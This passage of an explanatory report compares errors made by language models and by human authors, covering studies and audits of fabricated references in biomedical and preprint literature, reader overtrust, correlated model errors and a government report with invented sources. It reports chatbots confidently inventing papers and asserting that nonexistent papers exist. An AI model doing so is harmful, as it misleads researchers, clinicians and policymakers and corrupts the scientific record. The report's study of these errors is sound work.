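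Tay examined one nonexistent paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Some of the papers citing it were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so a person may have made the original error. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it searched the web, replied that the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal that only cited it. The paid version sometimes recognised the paper as fake, but its answers varied with the prompt. *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, by Han, Manoharan and colleagues, describes how human readers can make the same mistake, taking a search result as proof that a paper exists when it only shows that others have cited it.

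This seems to be happening more often. Zhao and colleagues counted references that they could not match to any real publication but that already appeared in Google Scholar, either as citation records or in the text of other papers. The share of such references rose steeply from 2024 in all four collections they studied. Some will be real works that nobody has put online, but there is no obvious reason for those to have suddenly become more common.

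To avoid labelling real papers as invented, Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as genuine if its Google Scholar record had at least three citations. Tay's nonexistent paper, with 43, would have passed. They knew this rule would make their estimate of invented references too low, and the error will grow as invented papers collect more citations.

A search index can also match an invented reference to a real paper. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill describe how Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited one of his publications. Cabanac did not recognise the title, which resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. Google Scholar had apparently matched the false reference to the preprint. In such a case, the index adds a citation to the real paper instead of returning an empty page or creating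 a new record.

Google Scholar has therefore become less reliable at returning no results for papers that do not exist. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two large open databases of research papers, do not appear to create records for references they cannot match, according to Tay. A search there for the paper with 43 citations should still find nothing, unless loose matching has attached the reference to a real paper.

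## How these errors differ from human error

Authors got their references wrong long before chatbots existed. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* reprints a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, that the sources cited in a medical text could be misquoted, unreliable or "occasionally even imaginary". To judge fairly what is new about models' errors, we first need to know how often people make mistakes, and what kind.

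### How often people misreport their sources

Researchers who study references distinguish citation errors from quotation errors. A citation error is a technical mistake, such as a misspelled author's name or a wrong page number. In a quotation error, the cited source does not support the claim.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations in medical texts from 1984 to 2022. It estimates that 16.9 per cent of quotations are wrong in some way and that 8.0 per cent contain a major error, which seriously misrepresents the source. In one example from the 1980s, authors wrote that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. A minor error from the same period changed 42 abscesses in 40 patients to "42 patients".

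The total also includes some secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review for a finding that the review took from another paper. The finding may be correct, so a reader who counts only false claims might put the rate somewhat lower. Rates also vary so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5 to 46 per cent.

Ten years earlier, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put the total error rate at 25.4 per cent. The newer figure of 16.9 per cent is lower because the analysis corrects for studies that counted errors per reference, although a paper may quote the same reference several times. When Baethge and Jergas applied the same correction to the older studies alone, they got 17.0 per cent. They found no improvement in quotation accuracy in almost 40 years.

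A reference with a technical error, such as a wrong page number, takes longer to trace, but readers can usually still find the paper by its title. Xu, Qiu and colleagues could do so for nearly all the references they checked in real papers.

Much less is known about how often people invent references on purpose. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led a large search for fabricated references in biomedical papers, describes a suspicious case in an interview with Lin (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI creating a crisis in biomedical research?"). The same two names appeared on 11 papers that one journal published within a year. The papers covered several unrelated fields and contained 15 fabricated references. This looks more like mass production than carelessness, but companies that sell ready-made papers can use chatbots too, so it is unclear whether a person or a program made up the references.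 Topaz says the study did not establish causes.

### A misread source or no source

According to Topaz, the main difference between old and new errors is whether the cited article exists. Careless authors gave the wrong page or misreported an argument, but the article they cited was real. A fabricated reference cites an article that does not exist, even though it has the right format, the names of real specialists and a believable date.

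Someone can usually reconstruct how a human quotation error happened. Baethge and Jergas mention authors who misinterpret a source, work under time pressure or revise a paragraph without moving its references. A reader who opens the source can see what went wrong and often what the author should have written. If a model invented the cited paper, there is no source to open, and the reader has to search for evidence from scratch even if the claim is true.

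The contrast is weaker for current models, because most of their faulty references now point to real papers. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a 2026 study, collected 2,736 references by asking the chatbot about 70 recommendations in orthopaedics. The chatbot had fabricated 7.1 per cent of the references, and 49.3 per cent were correct in every detail. The remaining 43.5 per cent cited real papers but contained at least one mistake, which resembles ordinary human carelessness.

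However, the details of these mistakes suggest a different origin. The PubMed number was wrong in 37 per cent of references and the title in 31 per cent. A person normally copies both from a database or the paper itself, so a slip changes a digit or a letter, whereas a model that does not look them up has to reconstruct them.

ChatGPT-5's error rate of 7.1 per cent and human authors' rate of 16.9 per cent measure different things, so they do not establish that ChatGPT-5 is more reliable. The first is the share of references that do not exist, and the second is the share of quotations that the source does not properly support. A reference to a real paper can still fail to support the claim it is cited for, and the orthopaedic figures do not measure how often this happened with ChatGPT-5.

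Human errors also depend on the state of the person. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), an article on the errors of clinicians and models, cites a survey of 6,695 physicians in which those with burnout or fatigue were more likely to report a major error. Models do not tire, but their accuracy can change when the same clinical information appears in a different order. A hospital can reduce errors from burnout or fatigue with shorter shifts, but these would not reduce the errors a model makes because of the order of information.

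### Do harder questions bring more errors?

People expect mistakes on hard questions and are less careful with easy ones. This is sensible with a human colleague but less so with a model, because the questions that are hard for a model are not always the same ones that are hard for people.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-4. The models were asked to add numbers, solve anagrams, answer geography and science questions, and edit text and data. Each question had a difficulty score from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of people expected to fail it.

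The models made more errors as questions got harder, but there was almost no level of difficulty at which a user could stop checking their answers. No LLaMA model reached 60 per cent accuracy on even the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. Science was an exception, with GPT-4 almost perfect on the easier questions. The models did not decline to answer more often as difficulty rose, so their extra failures on hard questions were mostly wrong answers.

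Those models are now outdated, but a newer test points to a larger mismatch. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, 544 short tasks that most people find easy. Four people had tried to answer each of 315 candidate questions without a calculator or a search engine. They did worst on mathematical and reasoning questions, with 76 and 77 per cent right, and best on questions about images, with 84 per cent. The order was reversed for the models, which ranged from 98 per cent on mathematical questions down to 83 per cent on images.

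Across 19 narrower kinds of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the sample was not representative. They therefore compare how the tasks rank rather than their scores. Visual perception errors made up 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, so the result is weak evidence of how models write medical text.

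The two studies seem to disagree because they compare different things. Zhou and colleagues compared easy and hard examples of the same task, while Kelly and colleagues compared one kind of task with another. A long sum can be harder than a short one for both people and models, even if counting the keys on a ring is easy only for people. A doctor's sense of difficulty may therefore be a reasonable guide to which questions of one kind are harder for a model, but a poor guide to which kinds it can handle. For example, copying a page number from an open journal takes a person no skill, but a model working from memory often gets the number wrong, especially if few other papers cite the article.

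Failure on one question also reveals less about a model's ability than about a person's. Kelly and colleagues arranged their tasks in groups of four that required the same skill and differed only in details such as names or layout. When one of the twelve best models failed in a group, it usually failed on only one version and solved the other three on all six attempts. A person who can do three such tasks can nearly always do the fourth.

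Klein and Kovacs (2024), in *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test*, had seen a cruder form of this in early chatbots. ChatGPT and Bing did better than about 95 per cent of people on a vocabulary test, but when questions came up again in a later session, they changed their answers in 14 of 33 cases. Sometimes they first answered correctly and later chose words that were not among the options. People who fail such a question typically do not know one of the words, but in these cases the chatbots had already answered it correctly.

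### Confidence when knowledge runs out

The evidence does not support the idea that human experts become less sure as questions get harder, which is one way they might be expected to differ from a model that sounds equally sure throughout.

In an American experiment published in 2013, 118 general internists diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two more difficult. They rated their confidence from 0 to 10 as information about each patient arrived in stages. They diagnosed 55.3 per cent of the easier cases correctly and 5.8 per cent of the difficult ones, but their average confidence fell only slightly, from 7.2 to 6.4. Reading the scale as a percentage gives only a rough guide, but it suggests the doctors were overconfident by about 17 points on the easier cases and 58 on the difficult ones.

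Other clinicians' confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, participants' accuracy on seven cases ranged from 35 to 70 per cent, while their average confidence stayed between 6.1 and 7.2 out of 10. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, a study of hospital residents, average confidence explained only 3 per cent of the differences in accuracy between residents.

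The doctors' actions were a slightly better signal of error than their reported confidence. The internists asked for more reference materials on the difficult cases, although those who felt more confident asked for fewer additional tests. The residents wanted further resources in 68 per cent of the cases they got wrong and 59 per cent of those they got right, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An overconfident doctor may still look something up out of habit or because hospital rules require it.

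Models differ in how often they express doubt. Kelly and colleagues found some hedging or an alternative answer in 39 per cent of wrong answers from Anthropic's models, 14 per cent from Google's and 7 per cent from OpenAI's. Models declined to give any definite answer in only 4 per cent of all wrong attempts. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models hedged correct answers, so a hedge from an Anthropic model may be a useful warning or merely a habit of style.

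People and models are more alike in their overconfidence than is usually assumed. The more important difference is in what they produce when they are overconfident. An overconfident internist states a wrong diagnosis, while a model asked to justify the same diagnosis can invent a trial, a patient count and a page number within seconds, details that readers normally take as a sign that the writer had the paper at hand.

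### Errors that models share

A second opinion helps only if the second adviser does not make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and the other from 349.

In the first collection, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. In the second collection, where most questions had ten options, the models matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different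 designs.

However, random choice is an easy baseline to exceed. A good examiner writes wrong options that tempt people with a partial understanding, so students who get a question wrong also tend to pick the same option. Kim and colleagues' figures show that models' errors are far from independent. They do not show that these errors are less independent than people's, because the study did not compare the models with human test-takers.

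Shared errors limit what a user can gain by consulting several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models with the right answer were often outvoted.

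*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares model errors with human errors, though in forecasts rather than factual claims. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of events in 568 questions, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. The article cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

A standard formula shows what this difference means. If n forecasters have errors with the same variance σ² and every pair has the correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

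σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The table gives the share of the original variance that remains after averaging.

| Forecasters | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 47% | 85% |
| 10 | 28% | 79% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 77% |

Averaging the forecasts of three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 removes more than half of the error variance. Averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 removes 15 per cent, and adding more such models hardly helps. However, the human correlations come from different questions, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Part of the gap between the human and model correlations could therefore reflect the choice of questions.

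Models do not share all their errors. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared people and models on questions about images. For 518 of the questions, at least 85 per cent of people answered correctly. Eleven strong models all answered 261 of these correctly, and there were only two that nine or more of the models got wrong. The other failures were scattered among the models. Invented references also differ between models, which is why agreement between models helped to identify real papers in Naser's experiment. Models seem to agree on a wrong answer mainly when the question offers a tempting one or when their training texts contain the same mistake.

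A widely used model can give the same wrong answer to thousands of people on the same day, none of whom has seen the others' answers. Human authors are not fully independent either, since they read the same reviews and copy references from one another. The nonexistent paper that Tay traced had collected 43 citations, some from before ChatGPT. But such a mistake usually spreads from one paper to the next over months or years, and each author has a chance to notice it.

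### Who answers for an error, and who learns from it

When a paper misquotes a source, its authors are responsible, even if a model wrote the sentence, and an editor can ask them to explain or correct it. Cohen and Yagel (2026), in *Did you cite your sources?*, warn authors that hallucinated references call into question the basis and validity of their work. An author who misread a trial can explain how the mistake happened, but one who pasted in a model's reference may only be able to say that they didn't check it.

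Correction also affects people and models differently. A doctor who learns that a dose was wrong may remember the mistake for years. A user who tells a chatbot that a paper does not exist will probably get an apology and a new answer, but the conversation does not change the model's parameters, so another user who asks the same question can receive the same invented paper. Some chatbots keep notes about a user's earlier conversations, but these help only that user.

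The record suggests that models, as a group, have improved more than human authors have. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement in the accuracy of authors' quotations over almost four decades, despite repeated warnings in medical journals. Models have improved within a few years. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, the share of fabricated references fell by about two-thirds from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. ChatGPT-5's figure of 7.1 per cent fits the trend, though it came from a different task and is not strictly comparable.

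To quote sources more accurately, millions of authors must each change their habits, and new authors join them every year. A developer can train a better model once and give it to every user. But users depend on the developer because they cannot correct the model themselves, and an update that makes the model guess more often also reaches everyone.

Baethge and Jergas suggest that journals could ask authors to state in writing that their quotations are correct. Such a statement gives authors a reason to check, because a false one could damage their reputations. A model can produce the same statement on request, but it adds no assurance because the model has no reputation to lose.

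### Two meanings of "systematic"

Writers often call hallucinations systematic errors, by which they may mean either that the errors occur in predictable places or that they have the same content each time.

Models fairly predictably make more errors about matters that are rare, recent or little cited, for the reasons given in the earlier account of pretraining. Errors also cluster in particular answers. In the orthopaedic test, ChatGPT-5 gave an average of 7.8 references per answer, and 49.3 per cent of all the references were fully correct. If errors had been spread at random, only one or two of its 350 answers would have had a faultless list, but 28 did. Short lists are easier to get entirely right, which explains some of the difference, but some questions probably also suited the model better than others.

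The content of these errors is often arbitrary. Three chatbots gave three unrelated answers when asked what PGGB stands for. One could have guessed that they wouldn't know such an obscure abbreviation, but not that their answers would be unrelated.

Other errors recur with the same content. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" persisted in several models because it was in their training text. Models also tend to favour the work of prominent authors when choosing references. In medicine, *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers* put the same exam questions to ChatGPT and DeepSeek three times. One question concerned the volume of fluid used to flush a dose of adrenaline into a newborn's vein. DeepSeek answered it wrongly in all three English runs but correctly in all three Chinese runs. ChatGPT was right in all three English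 runs but wrong in two of the three Chinese runs.

Repeating a question can expose an arbitrary error, but it would not have exposed DeepSeek's error about the flush volume. Asking in another language would have, though the user would still have needed a textbook to find out which answer was right.

Tedeschi (2026), in *The evolution of large language models and their impact on animal sciences*, mixes the two meanings by calling hallucinations systematic and comparing them with Type I errors in statistics, in which a test finds an effect that does not exist. Both involve asserting that something exists when it does not, but Type I errors are the standard example of errors due to chance. A test with a 5 per cent significance level will report an effect in about one of every 20 cases where there is none, and nobody can say in advance which one. Tedeschi's stronger argument is that hallucinations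 are an expected result of training that rewards answers over admissions of ignorance. This is a claim about their frequency, not their content.

Human errors can also be systematic, both in being predictable and in leaning in a particular direction, so the word "systematic" alone does not separate models from people. People are predictably overconfident on difficult cases, and doctors tend to overestimate the likelihood of diagnoses they have met recently, which pushes their answers toward those diagnoses.

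### The case against drawing a sharp line

A sceptic could argue that this contrast makes people look better than they are, because they also fill gaps with invented material. Kelly and colleagues included a question about an event that never happened, and three of the four people who attempted it named a real treaty. They accepted a false premise and supplied a plausible detail, much as the chatbots did when they explained serum neurostatin. Experts are also overconfident, and one in six quotations in the medical literature is wrong even though trained authors write the papers and reviewers read them.

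Models also make fewer errors than people on some tasks. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that scored 50 doctors on their diagnostic reasoning in written cases. The median score was 74 per cent for doctors with conventional resources and 76 per cent for those who could also use a language model, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. Outside medicine, *FlowBench* (2026) tested spatial judgement. In real scenes, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category, but in simulated scenes people did better than the untrained models.

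These results rule out the claim that people, unlike models, know their limits. They also make it hard to argue that a doctor's memory is generally preferable to a model's. For a patient choosing between a doctor's unaided diagnosis and a model's, the average accuracy of each source would matter more than the origin of its errors.

A lower error rate does not make the remaining errors easier to find. Readers have learned to look for human mistakes, such as a tired colleague mixing up two drugs or an author exaggerating a result. They are less used to doubting that a paper exists when its citation looks complete. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct, the participants often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they recognised as difficult.

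Combining diagnoses from physicians and models can improve accuracy because the two make different errors. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that most of the models it tested did better than the average physician. But when a model failed to list the correct diagnosis at all, an individual physician named it in 30 to 38 per cent of cases. Adding a physician therefore improved the result even for a model that was more accurate than that physician. The benefit depends on how the two sets of answers are combined, since the doctors in the 2024 trial gained almost nothing from having access to a model.

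### What a fair comparison would hold constant

Most of the available figures for people and models come from different tasks. The human rate of quotation errors comes from published papers, which co-authors, reviewers and editors could correct, while the tests of models used first drafts. People could also open the papers they cited, but many of the models worked from memory. Both differences favour people. A closer comparison would check first drafts from both, with the same access to PubMed or with none.

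People and models should answer the same questions, and the questions should not be chosen because one side is known to fail them. *Humanity's First Exam* gave both sides equal access, since neither had tools, but it included only questions that at least one model had failed. Using only cases that doctors had misdiagnosed would be unfair to the doctors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* adds that clinicians and models may both be described as overconfident but be overconfident about different patients. Only a test on identical cases can show whether one would catch the other's mistakes.

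A fair comparison also gives people and models the same freedom to abstain and the same penalty for an error. A doctor in a clinic can say "I'd have to look that up" without losing anything, while a model in a typical test scores nothing for the same reply. The examiners should not know who wrote which answer, and they should check whether every reference exists, has the right details and supports the claim.

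A comparison of model and human error needs several people and several runs of each model. One specialist and one medical student would give very different pictures of human error, and a single run can miss mistakes that a model makes only some of the time. For a hospital, the most useful human standard would be the staff who do the work now, with their usual workload and reference books, because the model would assist or replace them.

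## How false claims reach published papers

An invented reference enters the medical literature only if an author copies it from a chatbot into a manuscript and the co-authors, reviewers and editors let it through. Two audits in 2026 estimated how often this happens, and experiments on readers help explain why.

### Whether readers notice a wrong answer

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 300 people without medical expertise read answers to questions that patients had posted on the website HealthTap. Doctors wrote some of the answers and GPT-3 wrote the others. The researchers used ratings from four physicians to pick a more accurate and a less accurate set of GPT-3's answers.

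One group of participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right 50 to 53 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They rated their confidence at almost 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. A second group, who did not know the source, judged 95 per cent of the accurate AI answers valid, 87 per cent of the less accurate ones and 81 per cent of the doctors' answers. They were about as willing to follow the less accurate advice as the doctors' advice.

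The doctors' answers were short forum posts, some with typing errors, so readers may have preferred the AI answers for their neater style. The less accurate set also included answers that most of the physicians had marked only "maybe", so some were doubtful rather than plainly false. Even so, readers accepted 87 per cent of the answers in that set.

The wording and length of an answer also affect trust. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate from a model's explanation how likely its answer was to be right. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, people were more confident in the right one about 59 or 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The models' internal probabilities ranked such pairs correctly 75 to 78 per cent of the time, so the explanations did not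 convey much of the information in those probabilities.

Longer explanations raised people's confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations that opened with "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues considered only cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgements were clearly better. The participants were mostly answering questions outside their expertise, and an author writing about a familiar subject should do better. But authors may well turn to a chatbot for the parts of a paper they know least about.

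Specialists can also make mistakes, especially when an answer comes with sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians a model that searched guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cited what it found. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw the model's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

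In 48 cases, however, the physician had started with the right answer and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians already leaning towards the model's answer may have judged its sources more generously. The sources were also real. Still, if specialists give up right answers because a citation seems to support the model, an author in a hurry is unlikely to question a claim that has a citation.

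### Fabricated references in 2,810 medical papers

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz and colleagues published a letter in *The Lancet* reporting an audit of PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical articles. According to HealthDay (2026), their program scanned 2,471,758 open-access papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026, which contained 125.6 million references. It could check only the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number, which identifies an article in PubMed's index.

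CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the program looked up each PubMed number and compared the article it belonged to with the title and other details in the reference. If they did not match and several filters had not accounted for the difference, the program searched for the reference in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It recorded a reference error if it found the paper under another number, and classed the reference as fabricated if it found nothing.

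The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Many news reports give a 12-fold rise, which is the increase in fabricated references per 10,000 papers, from 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025.

Of the affected papers, 91 per cent had only one or two fabricated references. But a 2025 paper on connecting the ureters to a piece of bowel had 18 among the 30 checked. Each fabricated reference had a title suited to this narrow topic, the names of real urologists and a date of 2023 or 2024. Review articles, which other authors often use to find sources, had a fabrication rate 57 per cent higher than other papers.

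Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit. About 45 papers had received a correction, a retraction or some other response. Some of the papers were only weeks old when the audit ended, so publishers had had little time to act on them. It may also be that nobody had told the publishers.

In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, calls the findings serious but says the letter reporting them leaves out considerable detail about how the AI system worked. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, calls the analysis "simplistic" because it treats a reference mentioned in passing in an introduction the same as one that a conclusion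 depends on.

### An estimate of 146,932 in one year

Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references whose titles they could not match to a known work. Some references have always failed to match because of misprints or gaps in the databases, but the share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. They attribute the excess over the level before language models came into wide use to those models, without determining whether any particular reference was invented. For example, if 1 per cent of references failed to match before and 1.3 per cent do now, they would estimate that language models invented 0.3 per cent of references.

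They applied this method to 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three hold preprints: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The fourth is PubMed Central, from which they took a random tenth of the papers. The table gives their estimates for August 2025, the last month in the data.

| Collection | Invented, share of references | Invented, number in the month |
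|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The full-year 2025 total of 146,932 is a projection based on the trends continuing through December. Almost two-thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, so most of these references are in biomedical journals rather than preprints.

### Why the two counts are so far apart

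Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many invented references in PubMed Central for a single month as Topaz and colleagues found there in more than three years. The size of the collections does not explain the difference, since both groups used archives that gain around 60,000 papers a month. With about 51 references per paper, a rate of 0.27 per cent is roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with the *Lancet* figure of 51 per 10,000 for the end of 2025.

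Most of the gap probably comes from the 23 per cent of references that Topaz's program could not check. A paper that does not exist has no PubMed number, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if it carried another article's number. The model may have made up a number that happened to be in use, or the publisher's software may have matched the reference to a similar real paper, as a commenter on the Retraction Watch article suggests.

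Those excluded references number about 117,000 per 10,000 papers. If just over 1 per cent of them were invented, that would account for the whole difference. This is plausible, although the group also contains many books, web pages and articles from journals that PubMed does not cover.

The two groups also counted different things. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference only if a search for it found nothing in four databases. Zhao and colleagues counted any rise in unmatched titles, whatever the cause. Real papers whose titles a model has garbled can add to that rise, as can more frequent citation of reports that the databases miss. Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate conservative because their matching tolerates small spelling differences and accepts many doubtful Google Scholar records. But the estimate is conservative only if the rate of ordinary matching failures stayed the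 same after 2022, which they could not observe directly.

Precision and recall are standard measures of how accurately a program detects fabricated references. Precision is the share of flagged references that are fabricated, and recall is the share of all fabricated references that the program flags. If a collection contains 1,000 fabricated references and a program flags 40 of them along with 4 real ones, its precision is 91 per cent and its recall is 4 per cent.

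The *Lancet* audit's precision was also 91 per cent, so about 3,700 of the 4,046 references it flagged should be fabrications. Practical Neurology notes that the researchers did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the audit caught. If Zhao and colleagues are right about PubMed Central, recall was only 3 or 4 per cent. The *Lancet* count is therefore a minimum, but the audit identifies papers that journals can correct. Zhao and colleagues' figure is a better guide to the scale of the problem, although it is less certain and editors can't use it to find the affected papers.

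### Causes other than chatbots

Neither group saw how the authors wrote their papers. Topaz and colleagues list paper mills (companies that sell manuscripts), deliberate misconduct and uncritical use of AI as possible causes. They add that changes in which journals the archive includes may have contributed to the rise.

Some evidence suggests that language models contribute to invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimated how much of the writing in each arXiv field showed signs of AI assistance. Fields with more AI-assisted writing had more invented references, with a correlation of 0.44, and individual manuscripts showed the same pattern. However, paper mills that use chatbots to write manuscripts would also produce this pattern, so the correlation cannot distinguish them from other authors who use AI.

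Paper mills are unlikely to explain most of the rise in invented references, though they may account for some of the worst cases, such as the 11 papers from one pair of authors. If a few mills or careless authors were pasting in whole lists, we would expect many papers with a large share of invented references. In PubMed Central, however, the share of papers with half or more of their references unmatched rose by only 0.018 percentage points, while the share with up to a tenth unmatched rose by 1.43 points. Topaz told Retraction Watch that when a paper has only one or two fabricated references, they are in many cases probably honest mistakes by authors who did not check an AI tool's output.

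It is harder to explain why both audits found the steepest rise from mid-2024. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Topaz and colleagues put the usual delay between submission and publication at 100 to 200 days, so the first papers written with it should have come out in the first half of 2023. Zhao and colleagues found the same timing in preprints, which have almost no such delay. They suggest that authors began to produce more invented references when AI tools could search the web and assemble citations automatically. Authors may also have used chatbots at first mainly to polish their English and only later to find sources.

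### Who cites invented papers, and who gets the credit

Authors who cite invented papers tend to be less experienced. Zhao and colleagues counted how many papers the last-named author, often the senior member of a team, had published by the end of 2022. Compared with authors in the same field who wrote similar papers at the same time, those with invented references had published 27 per cent fewer papers in PubMed Central, 62 per cent fewer on arXiv and 73 per cent fewer on SSRN. Single authors and small teams had higher rates of invented references than large teams.

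Newcomers know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar, and a single author has no colleagues who might notice it. By 2025, these authors had largely closed the gap in output by increasing theirs much faster than the others. This is consistent with language models helping inexperienced researchers write more papers, though the study did not observe which authors used them.

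The invented references on arXiv also distribute credit unevenly. Their authors' names were 22 per cent less likely than those in real references to match an existing researcher. When a name did match, the researcher tended to be prominent, with 69 per cent more publications and 58 per cent more citations than authors in comparable real references. The names were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to be male. Well-known researchers' names appear more often in a model's training text, which would explain the bias towards prominent researchers.

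Maiberg (2026), in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reports that nonexistent researchers with recurring names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen are spreading through the academic record.

Real references may also shift credit. Zhao and colleagues found that the real references in papers with invented ones were also skewed towards prominent authors. Checking that every cited paper exists would not correct this.

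### What moderators and reviewers let through

Volunteer moderators on arXiv screen submissions with the help of software but do not systematically check the references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2 per cent of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, several times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators therefore turned away some of the worst papers, probably for other faults. But they rejected relatively few papers, so an estimated 78.8 per cent of the invented references still appeared on the site.

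Peer review did not remove many invented references from the papers that journals accepted either. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and checked their published versions in PubMed Central, where 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained. The figure does not measure everything that peer review catches, because it leaves out rejected papers, and reviewers may have rejected some of those partly because of their references.

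Fabricated references reach published papers partly because they look genuine and, as Topaz and colleagues note, checking references is not a standard part of peer review. A reviewer who knows the field might question an unfamiliar title, but the literature grows so fast that unfamiliar titles are common.

A journal's prestige offers limited protection against invented references. Zhao and colleagues ranked journals in PubMed Central by scientific impact and found clearly fewer invented references in the top tenth and more in the bottom tenth. In between, the rate varied from 0.11 to 0.24 per cent with no clear trend. Topaz and colleagues found that one unnamed publisher had more than 14 times the rate of the most selective journals.

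Once a paper with an invented reference is published, other authors can copy the reference, and the paper's text may become training data for later models. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the contamination "does not go away when the AI gets better".

### A government report on children's health

The best-known case in health policy is a report on the causes of chronic disease in American children, published in May 2025 by the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) commission, which was led by the US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The report cited more than 500 sources. A week later, the news site NOTUS reported that seven of them did not exist. One was a paper on adolescent anxiety attributed to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who said she had not written it.

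The *Washington Post* then found that some web addresses in the reference list contained a marker that ChatGPT attaches to its sources. The marker is strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT to find references, but not that ChatGPT wrote the report. The White House said there were formatting problems. The health department replaced the references and maintained that the report's substance had not changed. Zhao and colleagues cite *Science*'s coverage of the affair as an example of invented content entering government policy.

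President Trump had ordered the report as the basis for a national strategy, which the commission published in September 2025. Nobody has shown that an invented reference changed a particular measure in the strategy, and some of the report's claims could have rested on real studies, which is roughly what the department argued. But replacing a reference after publication suggests that the claim came before the evidence. NOTUS also found real studies that the report had described wrongly, including a sleep study of college students that it presented as evidence about children. Replacing the references to the seven missing papers would not correct such errors.

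Retraction Watch reported in late 2025 that a World Bank paper on obesity trends contained at least 14 fake references.

### What journals require

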